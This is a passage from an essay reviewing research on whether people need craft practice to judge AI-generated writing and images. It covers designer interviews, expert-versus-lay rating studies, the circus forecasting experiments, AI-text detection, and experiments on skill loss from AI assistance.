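Interviews give some idea of what experts do once a machine handles the drafting, though they can't measure how far ahead experts are. Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, asked 18 designers to invent an AI product with an AI tool's help. The designers speculated that their expertise might shift from execution to interpretation. They were better at recognizing how a concept could do harm than at saying what would make it good. The tool's suggestions could also sound authoritative enough to override a designer's own judgment.

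In *Creative Expertise and Generative AI in Visual Design Practice*, Matthews, Nairn and colleagues (2026) kept a close record of their own work. The five designers, who teach in Auckland, had ten days to create a Scandinavian cereal brand and had to try AI first for everything. They caught Greek imagery on a product named after a Norse goddess, a box that read "scanned man" instead of "Scandinavian", and copy that would have broken New Zealand's food rules. Most beginners would probably have noticed the misspelling, but fewer would have known the food rules.

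Some corrections depended on hands-on skill. When the tools could not fix a fault, several of the designers assembled the pieces by hand in Photoshop or Illustrator. In an earlier exercise by the same team, described in *Expert Eyes, Machine Hands*, one designer drew the lettering for a drink can himself because the generator kept returning fat logos.

Yet all five designers became complacent. Fixing one part of an image often broke another, and after enough rounds many accepted work they thought would not normally pass an internal review. They could still see what was wrong, like the Edinburgh printers who had no time to fix their work, but they had stopped insisting that it be fixed. No beginners did the same job, so we can't tell how much better the experts' cereal boxes were.

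Long experience in design does not guarantee skill with generative tools. *Vibe to Code* (2026) is a small study of interface designers with at least ten years' practice. One participant, who used AI less than the others, expected it to understand him or her and blamed it for poor results, while the others treated it as a source of drafts and blamed their own wording. This is only one person's case, but it fits Anand and Idan's finding that using the tool well is partly a separate skill.

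In the largest of these studies, *Expertise, Identity, and the Blurring of Everyday Work*, Dowsett (2026) interviewed 56 British designers from late 2023 and 44 of them again about a year later. They were happy to hand over routine jobs, but most resisted using AI for the skills that defined them, such as coming up with ideas, and several called this cheating. Pride seems to explain a good part of their resistance, though they may also have been best able to see the tool's faults in this work. In the first round, some dismissed its pictures as childish or generic. By the second, the output had improved, but many still refused, and one said that using it made you "feel a little bit dirty".

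The same designers were much more willing to use AI for work from other trades, a practice Dowsett calls "creative trespassing". One had come to see more value in it for "producing things that I don't know anything about". Another was generating storyboards that he would once have commissioned from an artist. After 22 years in design, he could tell whether a storyboard explained his idea to a client, but he was judging the drawing as a layperson.

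## Whether a person must be able to make something in order to judge it

The designer who generated storyboards was judging drawings he could not have made himself, as people have long done. Samuel Johnson, who had written a tragedy, remarked in 1763 that a playgoer may criticize a bad tragedy without being able to write one, just as a customer may scold a carpenter for a bad table without being able to build one. If he was right, the worried argument fails at its third step, because creative workers could stop making things and still judge them well. Most of the evidence on this question is older than generative tools.

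### Learning a craft by talking about it

In their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish doing something from understanding it. Contributory expertise is the skill and tacit knowledge needed to take full part in an activity, such as running experiments in a specialized science (summarized in a review in American Scientist, 2008). Interactional expertise is fluency in the language of a practice, which a person acquires by spending a long time among practitioners, without having to do what they do. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) argue that this understanding can equal a practitioner's "when it comes to making technical judgements".

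The best example is Collins himself. From the mid-1990s he spent years among physicists building gravitational-wave detectors. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, director of the LIGO detector project, about whether the team understood noise well enough. Barish said a 40-meter prototype had already brought the noise down almost far enough, and the extra length of the 4-kilometer detectors would make up the remaining difference. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with power recycling, a technique the big detectors would need to get more light. It had not, and Barish agreed that new noise might appear, though he expected only a boring, technical kind.

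Collins later passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in an imitation game, in which judges compare written answers and try to pick out the impostor. This took him nearly a decade among physicists, and the rules banned mathematical questions. He also tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself, by his own account futilely. He understood the field well enough to ask its director an awkward question, but not well enough to do the physicists' work.

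The book applies a similar idea to taste. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a reader's notes on the book, gives the example of an architect who can recommend tiles without having laid any, because she has experience of how people in the field judge them. Collins and Evans call this technical connoisseurship, and it is close to what an art director does when she picks an illustration.

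Goddiksen, in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, finds the distinction useful but says that Collins and Evans use it inconsistently and sometimes vaguely. For creative work, a bigger problem is that they test understanding through conversation. They ran imitation games with people who had been blind from a very early age, expecting to find the limit of what someone can learn from talk alone, and were surprised not to find it. But a blind person who can talk about seeing as sighted people do still can't see that a logo is in the wrong place. A sighted person, too, might discuss letter spacing fluently and miss an ugly gap in a headline.

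### What a sketch teaches

The opposing view is that people learn to judge by struggling with the work. Saharan, Saharan and colleagues (2026), in *What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy*, call this struggle friction. In their example, a designer sketching a layout draws a line, tries a composition and redraws it. When it doesn't quite work, she discovers something she had not understood about the problem. After enough attempts, she learns which marks work in which contexts. An image generator gives her a layout with most of those small decisions already made.

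Sketching might teach more than choosing does because it can show the effect of a single change. When the art director drags the date down an inch, she can see what difference that made. The generator's forty layouts differ in picture, type, color and spacing together, so she learns much less about why the one she prefers is better. Tools that can change one part of a picture at a time should reduce this disadvantage, if people use them that way.

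An imaginary Enthusiast in Saharan and colleagues' paper argues that prompting has friction too, since a wrong result forces people to work out what they wanted, and that older tools also shaped what practitioners learned. An imaginary Skeptic replies that some resistance teaches people about the work, while some only teaches them how to manage the system. The example of the designers of 1975 partly supports both, since they judged type without setting it but composed their own pages.

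The paper makes an argument rather than reporting a new study, and its definition of judgment partly settles the question in advance. Saharan and colleagues define judgment as a capacity that people form through sustained engagement with their materials, so someone who had learned to tell good layouts from bad by looking at ten thousand of them would not have it. Some of the research they cite also doesn't test judgment. McGuire and colleagues, for instance, found that people were less creative when they revised an AI's draft than when they wrote on their own, but those people may still have been able to tell that the result was worse.

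Struggling to make something may well be a good way to learn to judge it, but it may not be the only way. To find out, researchers need to study judges who know a craft well but do not practice it.

### Poets, teachers and students

Psychologists have compared different kinds of judges for decades, mostly to save money. The standard method for measuring creativity is the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile developed in the early 1980s. Researchers give a set of poems, collages or stories to a panel of experts in that form. Each expert works alone and rates the works' creativity relative to one another, without set criteria and without having to explain the ratings. Experts are hard to recruit, so researchers would like to know whether students could replace them.

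Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, collected 205 short science-fiction poems, which college students had about ten minutes to write. Ten published poets and 106 other students rated them. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was only 0.22, where 0 means the ratings are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The students' ratings accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in the poets' ratings.

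The average of the 106 students' ratings was very stable, so the large disagreements between individual students do not explain the result. As a group, the students had a consistent taste that was largely unrelated to the poets'. The result was different for short stories. When ten professional writers and 106 students rated 205 stories, the correlation between the two groups' ratings was 0.71.

Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, review many such comparisons. They also cover people in between, such as teachers, film fans and creativity researchers, who know more than a layperson but lack recognized standing in the art. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2013), in *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, added new tests of this middle group. The table gives correlations with the experts' ratings:

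| Kind of work | Lay judges | People with related knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Poems | 0.22 | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| Short stories | 0.71 | 0.67 to 0.91 |
| Films | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Children's collages | – | 0.44 to 0.65 |
| Mousetrap designs | 0.29 | 0.52 |

Some of these figures are less comparable than they look. The two results for poems come from different sets of poems, and a few lines written in ten minutes may not give a lay reader much to judge. The mousetrap figures mean little because there were only five mousetraps, so a correlation of 0.52 could easily be chance. The experts on film were critics, most of whom presumably do not make films.

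The cleanest comparison comes from the 205 short stories, which the professional writers, the ordinary students and four groups with related knowledge all rated. (The 0.67 in the table comes from a separate set of 27 stories.) The ratings of nine working English teachers had a correlation of 0.86 with the professional writers' ratings, and those of 12 students who did research on creativity had a correlation of 0.91. Random groups of ten ordinary students averaged 0.56. The researchers did not select the teachers or the creativity students for their own fiction, although some of them may have written it. If people could learn what writers value in stories only by writing them, these two groups should have agreed with the professional writers much less.

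Practicing an art does not guarantee that judges will agree either. In Hickey's study of children's musical compositions, which Kaufman and Baer describe, the three composers on the panel disagreed so much that their ratings were unusable. The music teachers agreed with one another and with the music theorists. Three composers is a very small sample, but the contrast suggests that teachers may learn a shared standard by hearing hundreds of pupils' pieces, which a composer may never do.

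People may even be able to learn such a standard quickly. Dollinger and Shafran showed five people with graduate training in psychology some drawings from an earlier study, along with experts' ratings of them. The five then rated 20 new drawings, and their ratings correlated with those of five artists at 0.87 and 0.90. This is impressive for such brief training, though the psychologists may have already shared some of the artists' taste. In one of Amabile's studies, nonexperts who rated children's drawings reached a correlation of 0.69.

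All these figures measure agreement with experts, so a student who disagrees with the poets is wrong by definition. Sawicki, Grzes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, instead compared ratings of 90 poems with where each poem had appeared. The best ratings by nonexpert people correlated with this standard at 0.38, which is still low, while those of Claude 3 Opus, a language model from 2024, reached 0.87. The model learned mostly from text, which is a little like learning a craft by hearing people talk about it. But language models also write poems, and this one's training text may have included some of the published poems, so it is a poor example of a judge with no experience of making what it judges.

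A more serious limitation for the art director is that the raters only gave scores, and in most of these studies just one, for creativity. Nobody asked them to say what was wrong with a work, though that is also part of judgment. Hekkert and van Wieringen came closer in a study of student art, where they had experts and interested nonexperts score originality, craftsmanship and quality separately. The two groups' scores were related for originality but not for craftsmanship or quality. People without training may therefore be able to recognize an unusual poster but not a badly made one, and many faults in generated images are faults of craftsmanship.

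### Forecasts at the circus

Justin Berg of Stanford avoided using experts as the standard. He asked people to predict how audiences would react to new circus acts, so he could check their predictions against the real reactions. In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, Berg (2016) studied 339 circus professionals: 177 creators, who devise acts; 120 managers, who decide which acts go into a show; and 42 people who did both jobs. He also studied 150 people with no circus background.

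Each participant watched videos of ten acts and estimated what percentage of the public would like, share and go to see each one. Berg compared the forecasts with the reactions of 13,248 members of the public, who each watched one act, rated it and could share it online. They could also give the performers some or all of a small cash bonus they had earned, which is a better sign of enthusiasm than a rating.

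Circus creators forecast the success of other people's acts more accurately than managers did, mainly because they recognized which novel acts would succeed. People who did both jobs came somewhere in between. Creators overrated their own acts, however. Managers did no better than people with no circus background, who beat them on one measure of accuracy, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations*.

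These results may support the friction argument less than they seem to, because most of the managers had once been creators, according to Lee's (2016) account for Stanford's business school. Their years of making acts gave them no lasting advantage over the public. Perhaps their judgment had faded or managing interfered with it, or perhaps the creators who became managers had never been the best judges.

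Berg's laboratory experiment helps to separate these explanations. He randomly assigned participants to act as creators, who spent time inventing new products, or as managers, who spent that time describing criteria for evaluating new products. Everyone then ranked four product ideas by how well they expected them to do with consumers. Berg already knew the correct order from consumer tests, and the best idea was also highly novel. The creators were significantly more likely than the managers to rank it first.

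Because Berg assigned the roles at random, better judges could not have chosen the creative job. But nobody in the experiment had time to learn a craft. The creators had only spent a while thinking up ideas, which Berg believes kept them open to unfamiliar ways an idea might succeed. If he is right, an art director might judge the forty layouts better after sketching a few of her own, even if she sketches badly. The test's weakness is that the right answer happened to be novel, so anything that made people favor novelty would have raised their scores, even if it would also lead them to back novel ideas that fail.

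Association for Psychological Science's *Who’s the Better Judge of a Good Idea* (2016) reports Berg's view that people who learn more about their field will probably get worse at predicting which new ideas succeed, and at best will get no better. His own results don't support quite such a general claim, since circus creators know a great deal about the circus and still beat the lay group. Government Executive's *The Best Judge of An Employee's Ideas Isn’t a Boss, but Coworkers* quotes a more cautious remark that fits the managers well, that knowledge of a field may lead people to undervalue novel ideas.

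Making things does not always improve judgment, even for people who still make them. Berg found that creators lost their advantage over managers if their own poor ideas had previously succeeded. Audiences had given them misleading feedback, which they presumably learned from. Acrobats seem to need accurate feedback as much as Bainbridge's plant operators did.

Forecasting popularity is only part of supervising creative work. The lay participants had some natural advantages in it because they belonged to the public whose tastes they were predicting. The circus managers may have been much better at recognizing acts that were dangerous or impossible to perform eight times a week, but Berg did not test this.

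### Critics, editors and producers

Creative industries have long trusted people who do not make the kind of work they judge. Film critics can damage a film without ever having directed one, and book editors decide which novels to publish. Collins and Evans mention sports coaches who never played the game. The existence of such people is the most obvious objection to the claim that judgment depends on making.

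Many of them, however, once made something themselves. Rick Rubin, who has produced records for Johnny Cash and the Beastie Boys, told an interviewer in 2023 that he had no technical ability and that artists paid him for his taste. But he had played guitar in a punk band as a student, and he programmed drum machines on early rap records. Pauline Kael, the longtime film critic of the *New Yorker*, worked on experimental films before she became known as a reviewer.

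This early practice may have taught them something essential, but their careers don't prove it, because people who love an art enough to judge it for a living have usually tried it, whether or not trying it helped. The famous names are also a biased sample, since nobody remembers the critics and producers who had poor judgment. These examples show at most that someone with a little practice and a lot of exposure can become an excellent judge.

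Editors and producers can tell us more about correction than critics can. A critic usually writes about a finished work and doesn't have to repair it. An editor has to get the work repaired, but can leave most of the repairs to the author. Maxwell Perkins, who edited F. Scott Fitzgerald and Ernest Hemingway and was not a novelist himself, persuaded Thomas Wolfe to cut tens of thousands of words from *Look Homeward, Angel*. Perkins had to judge what to cut, but Wolfe could write any new passage needed to fill a gap. Similarly, the record producer Rick Rubin can ask a band for another take without being able to play it himself.

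An image generator can take the author's place in this arrangement as long as it follows instructions. In the drink can exercise it didn't, and a designer had to draw the lettering by hand. An editor can replace a novelist who doesn't follow instructions, but an art director who can't draw needs a colleague to do the drawing when the generator fails.

Somebody has to work out the cause of a fault before it can be repaired. Johnson's customer can tell that his table wobbles, but he may not know whether a leg is too short or a joint is loose, and the carpenter needs to know which. A person who tells an image generator that a poster feels crowded may keep getting crowded posters. Asking for wider margins and smaller type may get her what she wants. Neither the rating studies nor Berg's forecasts tested this kind of diagnosis. Makers have probably had more practice at it, because they have caused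 many of the same faults and had to fix them.

People can learn some of this from others. A designer who has never worked a printing press can learn from printers why neighboring colors need to overlap, and will then notice when a file lacks the overlap. But she needs printers who will talk to her. Collins and Evans suggest that interactional expertise is parasitic, meaning that it decays or becomes distorted unless the person keeps talking with people who do the work, though they say this idea still needs testing. They claim more firmly that a group cannot develop a language for a practice unless some of its members keep practicing it. Perkins could learn about novels from his novelists as long as he worked with them. An art director whose studio no longer employs anyone who draws would have to keep up contact with people who draw elsewhere.

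## How experts and general readers judge AI writing and images

In two linked experiments on AI writing, trained writers and members of the public chose between a human's passage and a machine's without knowing which was which, and had to explain their choices.

### Imitating fifty authors

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programs in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, with three writers for each author. They received 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of a real passage, then wrote their own version of that passage from the summary in up to 450 words.

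The researchers gave three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) the same instructions. This method is called prompting, and the model reads the samples along with the request but does not change. The researchers also tried fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples. They bought the books of 30 living authors, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o summarize each one. They then trained a separate version of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into that author's prose. They left the passages that the writers had to imitate out of the training.

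The judges were the same 28 writers, who never assessed their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. They compared the results in pairs, one passage by a person and one by a machine. For quality, they picked the better-written passage. For style, they also saw the author's original and picked the passage closer to it.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread here. If readers choose the AI passage with probability *p*, its odds of winning are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and the human passage's odds are the reverse. Dividing the first by the second gives:

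odds ratio = (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))²

A ratio of 1 means no preference, and the squaring makes any preference look larger. The trained readers' ratio of 0.13 for the quality of prompted text means they chose the human passage about 73 percent of the time, a weaker preference than the almost eight to one that the ratio suggests. The table converts all the ratios in this way. Agreement runs from 0, the level expected by chance, to 1, when everyone made the same choices.

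| AI passage and question | Trained readers choosing AI (odds ratio) | Agreement | General readers choosing AI (odds ratio) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, better written | 27% (0.13) | 0.41 | 57% (1.82) | 0.08 |
| Prompted, closer in style | 29% (0.16) | 0.58 | 51% (1.06) | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, better written | 58% (1.87) | 0.67 | 70% (5.42) | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, closer in style | 74% (8.16) | 0.54 | 80% (16.65) | 0.26 |

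Fine-tuning reversed the trained readers' preference, but they still agreed with one another about individual pairs. Most of them preferred the machine's writing in some pairs and the person's in others. The general readers leaned toward AI as a group but agreed on individual pairs only slightly more than chance would predict.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) used the same 28 experts and task as the first study, plus a separate group of 131 lay judges, so it does not independently confirm the first study. It counts each pair once, by majority vote. The experts preferred the human passage in 82.7 percent of prompted pairs, but the AI passage in 62 percent of pairs after fine-tuning. These figures are further from 50 percent than those in the table because a majority vote magnifies a preference. The lay majority chose AI in 56 percent of prompted pairs and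 69 percent of fine-tuned ones. The 56 percent figure is too close to even to show the consistent lay preference for AI that the abstract describes.

The experts disliked the AI writing partly for its stylistic habits. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Experts tended to reject the prompted passages that Pangram rated most machine-like, partly because of clichés, while general readers hardly minded them. Fine-tuning removed most of these habits, so the experts can't have been reacting to an unavoidable feature of machine writing.

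The passages were short, and summaries specified what happened in them, so nobody had to invent a plot or write a whole book. The MFA writers were also imitating other people instead of using their own voices, which some of them may do badly. All three models are now old, so prompting a current one might narrow the gap between experts and the public without fine-tuning.

### The reasons they gave

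General readers praised writing that flowed well, was organized or was easy to follow. They often called a passage moving or beautiful without saying what made it so. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist famous for writing long sentences.

The experts' explanations were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 79 for general readers, and quoted more from the text. In an imitation of the French writer Annie Ernaux, a working-class narrator watches a rich girl in a restaurant. In one version, the narrator says of the girl's food, "In those days, I didn't know what yogurt was." In the other, she explains that her face and behavior gave away her class. Two experts independently preferred the first version because the second explained too much. An editor could act on that criticism by cutting the explanation, but would have much less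 to work with if told only that the passage doesn't flow.

Some weeks later, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers and told them what they had chosen. Many lost confidence in their own taste. One felt "pretty horrified", and another began to doubt their grasp of language. A third planned to run students' work through AI checkers. A fourth said they had been "looking primarily for just readability", which was not what they valued most in a book.

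Their distress is understandable, but they saw one-sided evidence. Before the interview, each writer received 15 pairs of passages. In ten, a judge had preferred AI to the writer's own passage, and in the other five, the writer had preferred AI to a colleague's. AI won every pair, although the experts had usually preferred human writing to prompted AI. The writers also seem to have thought that choosing AI meant they had failed to spot a machine. "You want to always be picking the person," one said. But they had been asked which passage was better written, and that could be the machine's.

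Lost confidence could still do harm, because a supervisor who no longer trusts her taste may accept drafts she would once have sent back, even if her taste is as good as ever. Neither study followed the writers into their later work to see whether this happened.

### Why studies disagree

Other comparisons of human and AI stories have produced very different results. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) combined five datasets covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. Business students preferred the AI text in 57.6 percent of comparisons, literature students in 23 percent, one group of critics in 13 percent, and a panel of critics and writers in 2 percent.

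To explain the differences, Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes of mood. For each reader, they trained a program to predict from these features which of two stories the reader would prefer. They grouped readers by the features that mattered most in the predictions. The grouping used no information about anyone's background, yet most lay readers ended up in one group and most experts in the other. The lay group's choices depended more on sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading, while the expert group's depended more on the variety of themes, the rhythm of the sentences and shifts in feeling. Marco and colleagues conclude that a single standard of good writing may be an oversimplification.

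They are probably right that readers want different things, but the studies also compared AI with different human writers. The business students compared a small language model's film synopses with those of average writers. The 13 percent came from critics who compared GPT-4 with Patricio Pron, an established novelist, and the 2 percent from a panel whose human stories came from the *New Yorker*. Any reader might choose AI less often against such writers. The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues is better evidence because both groups of readers judged the same kinds of pairs. It also found a large difference between experts and the public, though fine-tuning the models narrowed it.

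### Spotting the machine

A person can have the skill to recognize AI work or the skill to judge its quality without having both. The clearest evidence that some people can reliably recognize AI work comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers paid people to read 300 nonfiction articles, half of them written by AI, and label each as human or AI. Four people who rarely used AI for writing identified 57 percent of the AI articles in the first batch but also mislabeled about half of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Five people who often used AI for writing identified 93 percent of the AI articles and mislabeled about 4 percent of the human ones. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

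Russell and colleagues chose the five for their accuracy, so the group's success doesn't show that using a chatbot a lot is enough to judge AI writing well. After one frequent user did very well, the researchers tested ten more people who edited AI text and had professional backgrounds in writing or editing, and only four passed. Most of the final five were editors, writers or proofreaders, so their success could come from their craft, their experience with AI or both.

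Of the four people who did badly, three had worked with text, as a writer, a copywriter and an editor, but had barely used AI. The fourth used AI every day but worked in finance and operations. This suggests that recognizing AI text takes experience with both writing and AI, although four people are too few to establish it.

Familiarity with AI seems to help mainly because readers learn its habits. About two-thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude included someone called Emily or Sarah, a pattern that someone who read only one article could not have noticed. This knowledge can go out of date. One of the five readers treated slang and contractions as signs of a human writer. When a newer model, o1-pro, began using them, this reader's success rate fell to 17 percent, and then to zero when the researchers told the model how to avoid detection.

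Knowing a field well does not seem to be enough to recognize AI work in it either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, describes studies in which running coaches, surgeons who review research and university instructors all had trouble doing so. In one study, 63 lecturers correctly identified 57 percent of AI texts and 64 percent of human ones.

AI use may be getting harder to recognize when it only touches up a person's writing. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers labeled the altered posts human about as often as AI. They were twice as likely to be certain and wrong about an altered post as about an untouched one. Software does much better with text a model wrote from a prompt. *IdeaLens* (2026) reports that a recent version of Pangram flagged at least 99 percent of stories by four newer models, including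 GPT-6 Astra. A publisher who only wants to catch ordinary prompted text may not need people to detect it, but text from fine-tuned models could still get past the software.

### Artists and pictures

In *Organic or Diffused* (2024), professional artists told human art from generated images with about 75 percent accuracy, while the best software reached 98 percent. The study used generators that are now several versions old, and no comparable published test of professional artists with current generators seems to exist.

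In a much larger test in late 2024, a popular blog showed its readers 50 pictures, 26 of them made by AI, after removing generated images with obvious defects. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analyzed the answers of 11,123 people, who were right 61 percent of the time on average. People who called art their job or greatest passion and considered themselves experts scored 67 percent, compared with 59 percent for those who knew almost nothing about art. People who regularly made or critiqued AI images scored 65 percent, compared with 58 percent for those with no such experience. Both kinds of experience went with a modest advantage, but even the experienced groups were wrong about a third of the time. Many respondents presumably had both kinds, and the figures don't separate them.

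People do better with realistic faces. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that people averaged 85 percent accuracy at telling generated portraits from photographs, and people in their twenties averaged 88.5 percent. By July 2026, the best AI model had beaten the younger group. Faces may be easier because people have looked at them all their lives, whereas an invented landscape can look however the artist likes.

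The blog test also shows that people can confuse whether they like a picture with whether a human made it. Respondents believed that a human had made their favorite picture 77 percent of the time, while other people judging the same pictures thought so only 55 percent of the time. The effect was about as large for AI pictures as for human ones, and art experts were no less prone to it. Even among the people most hostile to AI art, 47 percent chose an AI picture as their favorite, and most of those who did thought a person had made it. People may say that a picture looks like AI partly because they don't like it.

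Readers' beliefs about who wrote a poem can also affect how much they like it. Chen and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment with ten poems, five by ChatGPT and five by poets including Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson. Readers who knew nothing about the authors rated ChatGPT's poems 5.3 out of 7 on average and the poets' 4.2. Among other readers of the same poems, those told that named poets had written them gave ratings 0.8 points higher than those told that an AI program had, though the poets' fame may explain part of the difference.

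An art director supervising a generator always knows that it made the forty layouts she is reviewing, whereas judges in blind tests don't know the source. Knowing this may make her too harsh, while automation bias may make her too trusting, and she can't easily tell which is happening.

Familiarity with AI can only partly replace craft expertise. Using a particular tool teaches supervisors which faults to expect from it, such as repeatedly naming researchers Sarah, but not how to tell whether a passage explains too much. None of these experiments settled the question by comparing the quality of criticism from frequent AI users without craft training with that from trained people with little AI experience.

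### When there is no answer key

Guesses about who made a picture can be checked because somebody knows the answer, but judgments of quality often have no right answer. The earlier example, in which a generator got one poster in twenty wrong, rests on the assumption that everyone would agree on which posters were wrong.

Many faults can be checked against a fact or a source text. A poster with the wrong date is one example, and another is the Catalan line in which Wehling asks who would be happy, which contradicts Vonnegut's text. If the art director and her client disagree about the date of a concert, they can look it up. Calling these errors requires no theory of taste, although finding them may take knowledge that most readers lack.

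Other faults depend on what the work is for. A ninety-word sentence is a mistake on a café flyer but may be right in an imitation of Wallace. A reader who objects to it in the imitation is applying the wrong standard, and the remedy is to state the work's purpose clearly.

Disagreements are harder to judge when people understand the purpose and still disagree. A general reader who prefers the explicit version of the restaurant scene has not made the kind of mistake a translator can make. To call her preference an error, the experts would have to show that she had missed something that would change her mind. Neither experiment tested this, but researchers could do so by showing general readers the experts' reasons and asking them to choose again. If many switched, the experts had probably noticed something real, although some readers might just be deferring to them. If few switched, the disagreement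 would look more like a difference in taste.

There is a good argument for using the public's standard. A publisher of popular romances has no obvious reason to pay for the approval of MFA graduates, and experts can misjudge what audiences will like, as Berg's circus managers did. But a single supervisor would find the public's standard hard to apply. General readers agreed so little about individual passages that she would learn almost nothing by asking two or three of them. They also usually see one work at a time, so they can't object that it resembles many others.

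Experts agree with one another more than general readers do, which makes their standard easier to teach and use, but they could still be wrong. These 28 writers came from similar programs and may have learned the same preferences there. One of them said the homogenizing voice of AI was no different from the "homogenizing impulse of American MFA programs". Still, once fine-tuning had removed the clichés, they chose the AI passages more often than their colleagues' passages, so they were not simply favoring human writers.

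On matters of taste, a supervisor should normally apply the standard of the people the work is for. A literary magazine and a supermarket will want different things, and both can be right. She should rely on expert knowledge for faults that those people would object to but can't see, such as a mistranslation or a borrowed plot, whatever a reader survey finds. Writing down the standard before looking at any output would also help, because she might otherwise drift toward whatever reads smoothly, as one of the writers did. For example, if the brief says that a passer-by must notice the date first, the art director can point to the sponsor's oversized logo as an error, rather than as a matter of opinion on which the sponsor may disagree.

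This narrows the case for craft training. When the audience's taste is the standard, a company can test two versions on a few thousand people and doesn't need an expert to choose between them. It still needs someone to find faults the audience can't see and to explain why the losing version lost in a way that helps others fix it.

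## What working with AI does to a person's own skill

A studio that relies on its art director to find faults the audience can't see needs her to stay good at it. If years of choosing among generated layouts have weakened that skill, she could probably regain it with practice. A successor who never learned it would need training.

Only an unassisted test can show whether people have lost skill or never acquired it, because their finished posters also depend on the tool. To measure loss, researchers need a before-and-after comparison, which seems to be missing for translators. To measure skill never acquired, they can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI, then test everyone without it. If beginners who start at 30 points out of 100 reach 50 with AI and 65 without it, the AI group has improved, but by 15 points less than it could have.

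Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that the largest records of AI use cover millions of conversations but don't show what the users can do alone. The experiments that test this rarely involve more than about a thousand people. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which scores earned with AI systematically overstated what people could do afterwards. Working without AI afterwards, people who had asked for its help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. This difference may exist because weaker puzzlers asked for help more often.

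### Creative tasks after the AI is gone

Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, ran two experiments with 1,100 people in total. In the first, participants had two minutes to think of unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a tire. For three rounds, some worked alone, some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, and some saw seven strategies for finding ideas. Everyone then played a computer game for a minute and thought of uses for a new object alone. The ideas of people who had seen strategies were significantly less original than those of people who had never had AI, and each person's ideas were more alike. People who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ significantly from those who had never had AI.

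In the second experiment, people looked for a word that links three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". The AI either gave them the answer or suggested related words and encouraged them to make the connection themselves. When everyone later worked alone, the people who had been given suggestions and encouragement were 10.6 percentage points less accurate than those who had never had AI. As before, the people who had been given answers did not differ significantly from those who had never had AI.

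Oddly, coaching did more harm than answers. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the coaching text was long and may have tired people out. The coach also could not respond to participants' attempts, and they never learned whether their own answers were right. Each experiment took only 10 to 12 minutes, too short for anyone to gain or lose much creative skill.

In *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), 61 students did creative tasks on five consecutive days, about half of them with ChatGPT and the rest alone. On the fifth day, the ChatGPT users' ideas earned an average total of 39.8 points for novelty, compared with 14.8 for the others. The next day nobody had ChatGPT, and the scores were 17.6 and 13.0, a difference that could be due to chance.

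The paper concludes that generative AI "boxes human creative capability in the long run", but its results show a temporary boost rather than a decline. The former ChatGPT users did not do significantly worse than the other group on any measure of creative performance, either that day or a month after the experiment. However, a study this small could have missed a moderate loss. The former users' ideas were still more alike after a month, with an average similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.33 for the other group.

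### Students, programmers and fractions

Larger effects have appeared in experiments on learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. One group practiced math with a standard chat interface to GPT-4, another used a version with safeguards, and a third had only textbooks and notes. The experiment had four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*.

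Fan reports that the standard chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48 percent, but that students who had used it scored 17 percent lower than the textbook group on a later exam without AI. The safeguarded version, GPT Tutor, drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. It raised practice scores by 127 percent, but its users did no better on the exam than the textbook group, though not detectably worse. The safeguards therefore removed most or all of the harm without changing the underlying model.

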